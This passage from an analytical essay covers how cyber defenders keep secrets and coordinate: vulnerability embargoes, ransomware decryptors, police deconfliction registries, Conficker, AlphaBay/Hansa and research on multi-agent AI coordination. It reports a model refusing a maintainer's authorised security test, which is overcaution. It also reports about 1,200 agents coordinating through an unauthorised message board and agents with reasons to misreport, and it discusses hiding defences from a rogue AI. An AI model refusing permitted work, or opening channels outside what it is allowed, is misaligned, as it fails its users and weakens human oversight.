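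The evidence was much weaker in 2025. Microsoft notified MAPP members three times between 24 June and 7 July about a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software for organisations, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025). Hackers linked to China began using the flaw on 7 July. MSPowerUser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that this was only hours after some members received details. Microsoft released incomplete patches on 8 July and final fixes on 21 July. By then attackers were exploiting the flaws on a large scale, and they took over more than 400 servers.

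Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws from researchers, concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere". He noted that the attack worked even against the patch released a day later. This would make sense if the attackers had known what the patch would do, but an incomplete patch can also fail to stop an attack by chance.

The timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems. With three notices in 14 days, an attack starting on a random day in that period would have about a one in five chance of falling on the day of a notice. Other people also knew SharePoint was vulnerable, because a researcher had won $100,000 for breaking into it at a hacking contest in May. A leak is a plausible explanation, but nobody has publicly shown that one happened.

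Microsoft restricted the programme anyway. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that the limits apply to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, which would include China. Slashdot adds that these companies no longer receive sample attack code and instead get a general written description when the patch comes out.

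FDD, a Washington think tank that wants other American companies to follow Microsoft, says the decision "appears to confirm" that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers, but a company can sensibly reduce a risk without knowing whether anything has gone wrong. A better argument for the restriction is that Chinese law gives all these recipients the same reason to pass information on. A company could obey the law, intend no harm and still be the source of a leak, so Microsoft would gain little by judging the companies one at a time. The drawback is that customers of Chinese security companies now get protection later than everyone else.

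### An embargo among about a hundred companies

In October 2026 an embargo on the details of a PHP security flaw failed even though no one leaked them. PHP is the programming language behind more than 70 per cent of websites, by some estimates. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI and the security company Calif separately reported the flaw on 11 August, and it could let an attacker take over a server. The security company Wiz also reported it. The foundation planned to release a fix on 22 October, and close to 100 vendors were preparing for that date.

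The two flaws stayed secret until two days before their planned disclosure, when their official identifiers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) describes a user who posted them on Hacker News, apparently unaware of the embargo. The information had presumably reached this person without a Traffic Light Protocol label or any other condition.

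Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts to build an attack, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP project brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. At 07:41 that morning, Chainguard, a security company in the embargo, published repaired versions of PHP. Attackers could then compare the repaired software with the old version while most defenders were still waiting for the release.

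Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release on LinkedIn. Lorenc cited how easily his company had found the flaw, how much was already public, and other vendors' reports of attacks. He said that disclosure guidelines permit an early release when there is evidence of attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that vendors had seen only unsuccessful probing. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

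Barnes is probably right about the rule, whether or not this decision was a good one. An embargo needs one named person who can declare it over. Otherwise, when 100 companies read the same ambiguous reports, the most alarmed company decides when the embargo ends for everyone, much as the least patient defender decides when to take down a botnet.

One leak also makes the next more likely, because the remaining members see less point in holding back. Chainguard might well have waited if the forum post and the video had not come first.

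The early release seems to have done limited harm. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes attempted attacks on the company's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. The first suspicious request arrived at 21:57 on 20 October, about seven hours after the identifiers began to circulate and almost ten hours before Chainguard acted. Only nine network addresses sent such requests in the first 48 hours. One company's decoys can't represent the whole internet, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also indicates that the feared mass attacks had not happened.

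### Announcing a discovery

Defenders sometimes inform the adversary by publishing what they know. They may have to publish, as Microsoft did with its court filings in the Zeus case, or they may want to reach victims they can't identify.

DarkSide was a gang that encrypted companies' files and demanded a ransom for the key. In December 2020 two researchers, Fabian Wosar and Michael Gillespie, noticed that the gang had reused keys for several victims, so one victim's key could unlock another's files. They began looking discreetly for victims to help. On 11 January 2021 the security company Bitdefender, which had also found the flaw, announced a free tool for recovering victims' files that anyone could download.

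DarkSide fixed the flaw within a day and publicly thanked Bitdefender for its help. Renee Dudley and Daniel Golden described the episode in an article for ProPublica and MIT Technology Review that May, after the gang had shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier. They presented the announcement as an example of security companies harming the common effort by promoting themselves. No one can know whether the flaw would have lasted another four months without the announcement.

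Bitdefender (2021) rejected the criticism. It argued that most victims never disclose an attack, so nobody can contact them all privately, and that an announcement at least tells them help exists. The company also compared its tool to a vaccine that helps people who have the current variant of a virus, even though the virus is likely to mutate. The argument about reaching victims is stronger than this comparison, which is flawed because a virus mutates whether or not anyone announces a vaccine.

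Some invented numbers show when each side would be right. Suppose 40 companies are still locked out, an announcement would reach 80 per cent of them, and quiet helpers would reach 20 per cent. Announcing would immediately free 24 more companies than helping quietly. If the gang attacks ten new companies a month, quiet helpers would free two of those a month for as long as the flaw lasts, so the flaw would have to last a year for them to free as many as an announcement. If quiet helpers could reach 60 per cent, announcing would free only eight more companies at first, and the quiet helpers would make up the difference in about six weeks.

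In 2020 the consultancy Unit 221B worked out how to recover the keys used by Zeppelin, another type of ransomware. It said nothing publicly for more than two years, because it expected the criminals to change their code as soon as they heard. Instead, the FBI referred victims to the company, which helped nearly two dozen organisations recover their files without paying, according to KrebsOnSecurity's account of November 2022. By the time Unit 221B described its method publicly, the gang had largely stopped spreading Zeppelin.

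This record is encouraging but small, and the criminals might have missed an announcement's importance or failed to fix the flaw. It still suggests that secrecy works best when victims already report to one place. Bitdefender and the two researchers also had no such place to check each other's plans. With one, the company could at least have considered the quiet effort before ending it.

Not every announcement helps the adversary. Phishers often break into an ordinary company's website and hide a fake bank page there, so a public list of phishing sites is also a list of websites with weak security. Some defenders kept their lists private partly for this reason. Moore and Clayton tested this risk in *Evil Searching* (2009) by checking how often criminals broke into the same websites again.

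They found that criminals returned to 19 per cent of the sites within six months. But sites on a public list were hit again no more often than sites known only to closed groups of defenders. The criminals also found victims by searching the web for software with known weaknesses, and these searches led to at least 18 per cent of the break-ins.

The lists' owners therefore had little evidence that secrecy protected anyone, while Moore and Clayton had already shown that withholding the lists kept phishing sites online for days longer. But the result is old, and criminals can now process a public list with far less effort. It also doesn't account for phishers who could check such a list to learn whether their own sites have been found.

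### A source who warns the target

Investigators reveal something whenever they ask a question. In September 2009 the FBI was following Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver from Colorado who planned to bomb the New York subway. Zazi reached New York by car on 10 September. That day, detectives from the New York police's intelligence division showed photographs of several men, including Zazi, to Ahmad Wais Afzali, a Queens imam who had helped the police before.

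The next day Afzali spoke by phone to Zazi's father and then to Zazi, and said the authorities had been asking about him. The FBI was listening to the calls, according to the federal complaint against Afzali. Zazi flew home on 12 September. The FBI had to search apartments in New York and make arrests sooner than it wanted. Afzali later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about the conversation and left the country.

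The two organisations wanted the same outcome, and many New York police officers worked on the FBI's terrorism task force. However, the police intelligence division ran its own sources. Its detectives had a good reason to ask someone who knew the men, but by doing so they shared the secret with a person the FBI had not chosen.

The phone calls may not have changed much. Police had already stopped Zazi's car at a bridge on the way into New York, and investigators had the car towed the next day so they could search his laptop. Zazi later testified that he had realised he was under surveillance and that the plotters had got rid of their explosives. The FBI's precautions may have alerted him before the imam did, because surveillance close enough to prevent an attack is also easier to notice.

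### What defenders' actions reveal

An adversary that can see what defenders do doesn't need an informant. When a bank blocks a domain, the malware's operator sees connections from the bank stop. When an analyst uploads a file to a public scanning website, the file's author can search for it there and learn that somebody has found it.

Software fixes are especially revealing because they show where the flaw was. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains cohttp, a library that programs written in OCaml use to serve web pages. In August 2026 someone privately reported to the maintainers that cohttp could give a visitor files from outside the folder it was supposed to share. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) explains that the library removed instructions to move up a folder before it decoded the visitor's request, so an attacker could hide those instructions by encoding the slashes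 between them.

The maintainers published a proposed fix for review on 14 August and released the repaired version about a week later. Madhavapeddy (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that his website began receiving requests of this kind about ten minutes after the proposal appeared. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes.

The conclusion is plausible but rests on timing alone. Scanners constantly send similar requests to websites, whether or not anyone has just published a fix. A count of such requests in the weeks before would show whether those ten minutes were unusual.

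Madhavapeddy's experiment on his own software is stronger evidence. Before studying the fix, he told Anthropic's Claude Fable roughly what kind of flaw to look for. It refused because of its security restrictions, but a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found several related problems. His AI agent then produced a working attack on a local server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy had to change models even though he was a maintainer with permission to test the code, and an attacker could have started with DeepSeek.

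Fixing one product can also expose others. In June 2026 the company Calif used public fixes for a flaw in some web servers to discover that Microsoft's IIS and two other products were vulnerable too. *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Calif as saying that "any capable AI model" could turn those fixes into an attack. The makers of those three products had received no warning when the first fixes appeared.

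Defenders can hide the reason for an action even when they can't hide the action. In the Second World War, the Allies often located Axis supply convoys by decrypting German and Italian messages. Before attacking a convoy, they sent a reconnaissance plane over it so that the crews would think the plane had found them. A defender who wants to block an adversary's domain could similarly wait until a public report mentions it, or block it along with hundreds of others. However, the domain keeps working during any delay.

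### Does secrecy still matter?

Some defenders now doubt that keeping flaws secret is worth much. Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers used to owe finders a quick response because finders supplied scarce insight and confidentiality. AI models can now supply the insight to anyone. Attackers can use a model to look for flaws in a program instead of waiting for somebody to publish them, so embargoes "don't matter nearly as much as they used to".

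The PHP flaws support much of this. Calif and OpenAI reported the same fault on the same day. On 16 October, a researcher told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP, and that night the company found the flaw with an AI model and a basic prompt. Madhavapeddy also cites an industry average suggesting that attackers now start using a flaw a week before its patch is released, compared with about 63 days after release in 2018 and 2019. Attackers who use a flaw before a patch exists can't have learned of it from the patch.

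But the PHP embargo also seems to have given the maintainers about two months to work on a difficult fix. The flaw was in versions of PHP going back to 5.4, which came out in 2012, and several companies found it with AI in the summer of 2026. Attackers could presumably have done the same. Yet *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known exploitation attempts to 17 October, which was 67 days after the first report. Those attempts could have come from attackers who found the flaw themselves, from an earlier leak, or from defenders testing their work. Skilled attackers might also have used the flaw before then without anyone noticing.

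A hint is valuable because it helps attackers decide where to spend their time. Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an AI agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when it had their descriptions, and only one when it didn't. Today's models need much less help, as Chainguard's single night of searching shows, but Chainguard searched PHP that night because of a hint.

Valsorda's own argument supports this. He says that defenders now struggle mainly to work out which of an AI's many findings are real, and that attackers probably have the same problem. A leaked report solves it for attackers by giving them a finding that an expert has already confirmed. Valsorda also concedes in a footnote that not quite everyone can run the best models yet, and expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months, which is about as long as the PHP maintainers needed.

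Embargoes have therefore become shorter and more fragile. A long embargo among 100 companies now seems a poor choice, because a rumour is enough to break it and many outsiders can find the flaw anyway, but a short one among the few people writing the fix still makes sense.

Valsorda was writing about flaws in software, and the argument applies to a secret in a hunt only when the adversary already has the thing that contains it. Anyone can download PHP and examine it. A ransomware gang can examine its own program too, so it could now ask an AI model to check for the sort of mistake that DarkSide and Zeppelin made. Researchers who discover such a mistake will probably have less time to use it than Unit 221B had.

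Only defenders' records, messages and plans show which of an adversary's servers a defender has taken over, which of its associates is talking to the police, or when a takedown will happen. The adversary can't learn these facts by analysing code, so it has to steal them, hear them from somebody, or infer them from what defenders do. AI could make inference easier, because software can monitor every domain, account and code change that matters to the adversary and detect when several change together.

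The distinction affects Bengio's proposal for a network of laboratories that would keep their defensive methods from a rogue AI. If the AI is as capable as the laboratories' own systems, it may work out many of those methods, so secrecy would only delay it. The laboratories would gain more by hiding which computers they are watching and what would make them act. They could share methods and software flaws with a large group, accepting that some will leak, while telling only a handful of people the target and timing of an operation.

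## How deconfliction registries and joint operations work

Defenders who tell almost nobody their targets and timing can easily interfere with each other's operations. American police run registries to prevent this. An officer can check a registry for conflicting operations without either side revealing much about what it is doing.

For police, the danger is partly physical, since two undercover teams may mistake each other for criminals. Police use event deconfliction to find operations at about the same place and time, and target deconfliction to find investigations of the same person, phone number, vehicle or bank account. The Omaha Police Department's *Deconfliction* policy calls for both at the start of an investigation. Checking only on the day of a raid may prevent a shooting, but it is too late to prevent months of duplicated work.

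### From an entry to a phone call

Suppose a detective plans an undercover drug purchase in a car park at 8 pm on Thursday. The detective enters the place, date and time into one of three free systems (RISSafe, Case Explorer or SAFETNet) or phones a local centre whose staff enter them. The systems accept any planned investigative operation that requires an officer to appear at a set place, according to NCIRC's *Officer Safety Event Deconfliction Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), a federal guide for police. The guide's examples range from stings and search warrants to parades and funerals.

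The system compares the entry with the others it holds and sends a query to the other two systems. If nothing matches, the detective may receive a clearance number to write on the operations plan, which a supervisor reviews. If another agency is watching a house across the street at the same hour, each officer receives the other's name, agency and phone number, along with an identification number for the conflict. The people who run the systems don't release operational details. The officers have to call each other before they go ahead, and they decide how much to say.

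Target checks work much the same way. The Drug Enforcement Administration's system, DICE, compares phone numbers, email addresses, bank accounts and number plates. When it finds a match, it gives the investigator the other party's contact details, but not the matching record.

The federal government funds 33 regional anti-drug programmes called High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas (HIDTAs), and each must offer both kinds of check. Fifteen use Case Explorer, nine use RISSafe and nine use SAFETNet, according to the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas Program 2026 Report to Congress* (2026). The Department of Justice's undated summary, *RISSafe*, reports a total of more than 300,000 operations and 100,000 conflicts for that system. In 2025, the Washington and Baltimore programme recorded 1,950 event deconflictions, or about five a day, and compared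 51,755 pieces of case information. W/B HIDTA (2026) describes event deconflictions as alerts about nearby operations.

RISSafe recorded one conflict for every three operations, but a conflict means only that two entries met the matching rules. Many pairs of teams would have passed each other without incident, and one operation can conflict with several others. These figures show that police often work close together without knowing it, but they don't measure how many injuries or ruined cases the phone calls prevented.

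### Officers who do not check

The systems can't warn anyone about an operation that nobody entered. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Model Law Enforcement Event Deconfliction Act* (2021) would make using the systems compulsory because some agencies don't take part and preventable incidents still happen. Federal agencies have long had the same problem. DOJ OIG's *Coordination of Investigations by Department of Justice Violent Crime Task Forces* counted 84 cities in 2005 where Justice Department agencies ran two or more violent crime task forces. The department required only the anti-gang teams to deconflict.

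The best evidence comes from *A Joint Review of Law Enforcement Cooperation on the Southwest Border* (2019), by the inspectors general of the Justice and Homeland Security departments. They surveyed agents of the FBI and of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which investigates cross-border crime. Of the 980 agents who replied, 37 per cent reported at least one failure by the other agency to deconflict or share information in the previous three years. Seventy said a target had escaped arrest as a result, 55 that a confidential source had been compromised, and 29 that one side had mistaken the other for criminals.

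Only a third of the agents replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to. Respondents also saw the other agency's faults more clearly than their own. Nearly all who had encountered an overlap said they had acted to resolve it, yet 275 said the other agency had begun investigating their target without checking with them.

Both departments required their agents to use DICE, but 143 respondents (29 per cent of the FBI's and 9 per cent of HSI's) used no electronic system for target checks. If those agents never enter their targets and the rest always do, there is only about a 65 per cent chance (0.71 × 0.91) that both investigators in a randomly chosen overlap between the two agencies are in the system. A registry that most agents use can therefore still miss about a third of such overlaps.

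Some agents didn't know about the rule, and others had no time to follow it. In one kidnapping case, FBI agents who hadn't deconflicted drew their weapons on HSI agents before recognising them. Only about half of respondents said they were comfortable checking targets with the other agency. HSI's parent agency issued its own deconfliction policy in February 2019, after the survey, so practice may have improved.

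A correct entry can still fail to prevent a conflict if it is removed too soon. FBI agents once raided a home and learned from the residents, who produced business cards, that HSI had already raided it. Both agencies had used the same regional system, but HSI entered its operations only the day before and kept them in the system for 24 hours, while the FBI's local practice was to keep entries for at least six months. The FBI paid the owner about $3,000 for the damage.

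In another case, an HSI agent entered a target in DICE, but the FBI seized the evidence without calling, and HSI had to close its case. A deconfliction system can give agents each other's phone numbers, but it can't settle which agency should give way or make anyone call.

### Why a pointer leaks less than a shared file

Engineers call this a pointer system because a match directs an officer to a person instead of opening a file. The officer learns that one other agency is interested, but must persuade that person to reveal more. Without a match, the officer learns nothing about anyone else's work. A match therefore reveals much less than a finder discloses to a clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle, which needs the details of a flaw to check it.

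The design also discourages snooping. A corrupt officer could enter a drug dealer's address to find out whether anyone was watching it, but a match would also alert the investigators and give them the officer's name. By then, the dealer might already have left.

A thief who copied the whole database would set off no such alert, and a list of every planned raid in a region would be very valuable to the targets. FBI agents told the inspectors that they typically keep public corruption cases out of the nationwide systems because the suspects may be officials with access. They can check these cases through a more discreet centre run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, but colleagues who use only the ordinary systems will not see any conflict.

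Deleting entries quickly would leave less to steal. HSI's 24-hour limit had that advantage, but it also led to the second raid on the same house.

### Matching lists without a registry

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest to each other or giving either list to a third party. Replacing each entry with a fingerprint, as defenders do with files, wouldn't keep entries such as phone numbers private, because there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers and a computer could fingerprint every one and compare the results with the list.

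One common version raises numbers to secret powers. Suppose police are watching three servers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and a company plans to seize Birch, Elm and Fir. Both use the same public rule to turn each server's address into a number. The police pick 3 as their secret power, and the company picks 5. Each time they raise a number to a power, they keep only the remainder after dividing by 107.

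The police raise their numbers to the power of 3 and send the results to the company. The company raises its own numbers to the power of 5 and sends those to the police. Each side then raises the numbers it received to its own secret power and returns the results in the same order.

| Server | Whose list | Starting number | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Police | 4 | 64 | 34 |
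| Birch | Police | 9 | 87 | **49** |
| Cedar | Police | 25 | 3 | 29 |
| Birch | Company | 9 | 92 | **49** |
| Elm | Company | 16 | 83 | 86 |
| Fir | Company | 36 | 48 | 61 |

Cubing a number and then taking the fifth power gives the same result as doing so in the reverse order, so a server on both lists ends up as the same number. Both sides see 49 twice and know from the order that it stands for Birch. The police also see 86 and 61, but can't turn them back into Elm and Fir without the company's secret power. With numbers this small, they could find that power by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers too large for that to be feasible.

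A company could check thousands of domains against researchers' sinkholes this way, and the researchers would learn of the takedown only if it affected them. That would remove one excuse for ignoring a sinkhole registry, as Microsoft did before the Citadel takedown.

The method hides entries that don't match, but a participant can still submit guesses. An adversary who joined under a false name could enter its own servers and find out which ones the police were watching. Defenders would have to vet participants, limit how many entries each can submit, and perhaps require proof that an entry belongs to a real case.

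The basic method also finds only exact matches. A misspelt domain won't match the correct spelling, and two raids on the same street match only if the participants first agree to divide the map into squares and the day into hours. Above all, the method can't find a conflict with someone who didn't take part.

### The Conficker Working Group

A registry leaves each defender in charge of its own operation, but stopping some threats takes many defenders acting together. One such threat was Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and reached millions of them. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names and checked them for instructions. The worm's author could take command by registering just one of these domains, so defenders had to block them all.

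At first, individual researchers bought the domains by hand. By February 2009 they had joined with Microsoft, antivirus companies, the companies that run domain endings such as .com, and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. ICANN waived its registration fees. The group pointed the domains at sinkholes and pooled the data at Georgia Tech, which competing companies accepted as neutral.

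The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study of the effort's lessons for the Department of Homeland Security, credits the members with keeping the worm's author from using the botnet for a major attack. The study draws on interviews with 15 members, who also commented on a draft, so it may be generous to them, though it reports their failures openly. In March 2009 the group missed two domains, or three according to another passage, and more computers received a new version of the worm. The worm generated 250 domains a day, so the group had blocked over 99.9 per cent of that month's total. Blocking Conficker was a weakest-link task because the worm could update through a single missed domain.

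The author seems to have written the new version in response to the group. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domains a day under 116 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national operators to help, though some doubted that their laws allowed it. Nearly all cooperated, and on 1 April nothing happened. A week later the author used direct connections between infected computers, rather than the domains, to install a spam program and fake security software on some of them.

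Members checked domains every day, many working nights and weekends around other jobs, and several described burnout. They recommended hiring two or three people to keep track of details, which seems a small expense for avoiding the March mistakes. Members also had to investigate domains that already had owners, such as one belonging to Southwest Airlines that infected computers were due to contact on 13 March.

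By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people. It was too big for making decisions, and some members feared that the author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams, which worked better but didn't always keep each other informed. Most members who discussed the US government said it took their information and gave little back, and one described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge".

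The group also never agreed on when its work would be finished. It could keep instructions from reaching the infected computers but couldn't remove the infection, and at least five million were still infected when the interviews took place. ICANN's *Conficker Summary Review* (2010) covers nearly a year of containment. Some national operators eventually stopped blocking the newer version's domains because of the cost.

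### AlphaBay and Hansa

Police can do more with a joint operation if they also coordinate what they keep secret. In 2017 the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were preparing to close AlphaBay, then the largest criminal market on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' locations. Dutch police were separately planning to take over a smaller market, Hansa. After the agencies compared plans, the order of the two operations became the most important part of the joint plan.

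On 20 June Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, after German police arrested its two administrators. On 5 July Thai police arrested AlphaBay's founder, and the site went offline without explanation. Many of its users assumed the owner had run off with their money, and they looked for another market. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported that the number of people joining Hansa rose eightfold. The police closed Hansa on 20 July and announced both operations together.

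During that month the Dutch altered the site's software to record passwords and capture messages before encryption. They passed about 10,000 foreign buyers' addresses to Europol. If the Dutch had closed Hansa first, its users would probably have moved to AlphaBay. If the Americans had announced their success on 5 July, sellers would have been more suspicious of every other market.

To keep up the deception, officers had to impersonate the administrators around the clock and settle disputes between dealers and customers. They also had to let the drug trade continue, at roughly 1,000 transactions a day, although they banned the sale of fentanyl. The public bore the harm from these sales, and the buyers had no say in the operation.

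The plan also depended on people outside the police. Bitdefender provided the lead to Hansa in 2016. If the company had published its discovery, as it later did with DarkSide's mistake, the police could not have run the market in secret. The results were temporary, because dealers moved to other sites and AlphaBay reopened under a former administrator in 2021.

### Europol's taskforce and Operation Endgame

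Europol set up the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce in September 2014 so that agencies would not have to build trust from scratch for every operation. Participating countries, including some outside the EU such as the United States, post cybercrime officers to Europol's headquarters in The Hague. The officers propose cases, choose together which to pursue, and can ask each other in person whether their countries are already investigating a suspect. They still work for their own governments, so each country can keep a sensitive case to itself.

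The inspectors' survey on the Mexican border gives some support to this arrangement, since FBI and HSI agents on joint task forces reported better deconfliction and more comfort sharing information than other agents did. The task forces may not explain the whole difference, because agents who already cooperate well may be the ones who join. One group in San Antonio succeeded without sharing an office, but its members told each other how their agencies measured their performance, and a prosecutor decided who did what.

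Operation Endgame, which Europol has coordinated since 2024, targets the malware that criminals use to get into computers before they steal data or install ransomware.

| Main action | Targets included | Servers taken down | Domains seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Smokeloader, TrickBot | More than 100 | More than 2,000 |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, TrickBot | About 300 | About 650 |
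| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,000 | 20 |

For the first action, Europol held more than 50 coordination calls with the countries involved. Over 20 officers from four countries worked at its command post, and hundreds more took part elsewhere. The immediate result was only four arrests, but the operation was probably more worthwhile than that number suggests, because the police also seized records. In 2025 they used a seized customer database to find people who had bought access to computers infected with Smokeloader.

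Coordination can stop defenders from spoiling each other's work, but it doesn't keep an adversary from rebuilding. TrickBot appears twice in the table, and Cyber Command and Microsoft had already attacked it separately in 2020. Police also had to act twice against StealC in 2026.

### The key the FBI held back

A joint operation can also delay help for people who have no part in it. In early July 2021, the Russia-based gang REvil spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses through Kaseya software, which many IT companies use to manage their clients' computers. The FBI got into the gang's servers and obtained a key that would unlock the victims' files, but withheld it for about three weeks.

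According to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*, the FBI withheld the key because it and other agencies were planning an operation to disrupt REvil and didn't want to warn the gang, and because a government assessment had found the harm less severe than officials first feared. iTnews' *US Feds sat on REvil decryption key for three weeks* reports that the operation never took place because the gang went offline on its own. REvil disappeared on 13 July, and the FBI released the key on 21 July, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI Withheld REvil Decryption Key, Victims Left Panicking* (2021).

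The delay was expensive for the victims, which included schools and hospitals. Analysts put the avoidable recovery costs at millions of dollars. This figure is vague, but modest assumptions are enough to reach it. If half of the 1,500 businesses were still locked out on 13 July and each lost $1,000 a day, the last eight days alone would have cost them $6 million.

Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told a Senate committee that the agencies "make the decisions as a group, not unilaterally". He added that they needed time to marshal resources around the world and to test the key, according to MSSP Alert's *FBI Withheld REvil Ransomware Decryptor Key as Some MSPs Suffered Encryption*. Testing matters because a faulty tool can destroy files. Once Kaseya had the key, though, it asked the security company Emsisoft to build a new tool and released it the next day. Emsisoft knew REvil's software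 well, but the FBI could presumably have asked it for help too.

Bryan Vorndran, who led the FBI's cyber division, offered the House a different defence that November. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said that people whose relative had a disease would probably accept some discomfort for a treatment that eradicated it. But unlike a patient who agrees to treatment, Kaseya's customers were never asked, and most of the benefit would have gone to REvil's future victims instead of to them.

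Waiting may still have been right at first. The FBI couldn't know that the gang would vanish, and a successful operation might have prevented many similar attacks. The FBI could hardly have asked 1,500 businesses for permission without the gang finding out. But the case for waiting became much weaker on 13 July, when there was no longer an active gang to surprise. REvil might have come back, as it did in September, but that chance was a poor reason to keep a hospital's files locked. The agencies could have agreed beforehand on a date or event that would release the key automatically. Without such a rule, they had to make another joint decision to end the delay, and the victims had no say in it.

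## How well AI agents coordinate with one another

The officials who held back REvil's key could phone each other and reach a decision, even if they took too long. AI-assisted defenders would leave some of this coordination to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. One defender's agent might ask another's whether anyone is watching a server, or agree to delay a takedown.

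Researchers have mostly tested groups of agents that share an owner and a goal, using programming, office work and simple games. Coordination is easier in these tests than in a hunt, where the agents would work for different owners who may want different things.

### Agents on the same team

Early results were poor. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agents working in groups and identified 14 ways they failed, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). Some groups were badly designed, some had agents that misunderstood each other or pursued conflicting objectives, and some never checked their results. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models wouldn't be enough, because even "organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed.

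Adding agents improves performance on some tasks and reduces it on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 35 per cent on average and a team with a coordinator scored 63 per cent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 57 per cent and a team whose members didn't communicate scored 17 per cent.

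Financial research is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another reads the news. Making an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps, and teams of agents wasted effort by having one agent check supplies that all of them could already see. A hunt involves both kinds of work, since searching records for an adversary's domains is easy to divide, but each step of a takedown depends on the one before it.

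Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator who checked the work. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did. Central checking is still worth having, but these results don't mean that uncoordinated agents would raise 17 times as many false alarms.

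*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave pairs of agents a harder test of cooperation, consisting of 652 programming tasks. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the same software, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

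On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. If each extra agent brought another feature that could fail, some decline was inevitable. But independent failures alone would have reduced success only to about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four, so coordination problems probably account for the rest of the decline.

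The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes between their edits but didn't significantly raise their success rate. One pair carefully agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 42 per cent to an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing, and 32 per cent to an agent not doing what it had promised.

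Pairs of agents that exchanged a plan in their first message made clashing edits 29 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for pairs that didn't. The difference held at nearly every level of difficulty, so it isn't only because agents plan more on easy tasks. This is some evidence that deconfliction helps agents too.

Better organisation has since removed most of the penalty for working in pairs. *Relic* (2026) describes a system for organising agents and tests it on the same benchmark. In the fairest comparison, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.6.

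| Arrangement | Pairs of features completed |
|---|---|
| One agent adds both features | 26 of 47 (55%) |
| Two agents, the benchmark's standard arrangement | 13 of 47 (28%) |
| Two agents organised by Relic | 28 of 47 (60%) |

The newer model cooperated no better in the standard arrangement, where pairs still succeeded half as often as one agent. Pairs of the same model did much better once the arrangement changed, which supports Cemri and colleagues' conclusion. But the pairs' 28 successes are too close to the single agent's 26 to show that two agents are better than one.

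Large groups of agents can coordinate without anyone organising them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that worked together through an unauthorised message board, though all came from one developer, OpenAI.

### Agents with different owners

Agents that share an owner can take a dispute to that owner. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes rules for agents with different owners, points out that these agents have no common authority. Their owners may have different safety policies and attitudes to risk, or reasons to misreport what they are doing. Each owner also needs a way to verify afterwards who decided what. Microsoft and Fox-IT had all of these difficulties in their dispute over the Zeus takedown, which did not involve AI.

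*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents that each represented a different person. Five agents, running a mix of models from seven families, had to schedule five meetings one after another. Each agent could see only its own person's calendar. Each meeting required three of the agents and was booked only if all three independently put it in the same slot. The agents could message each other but were told not to reveal private details.

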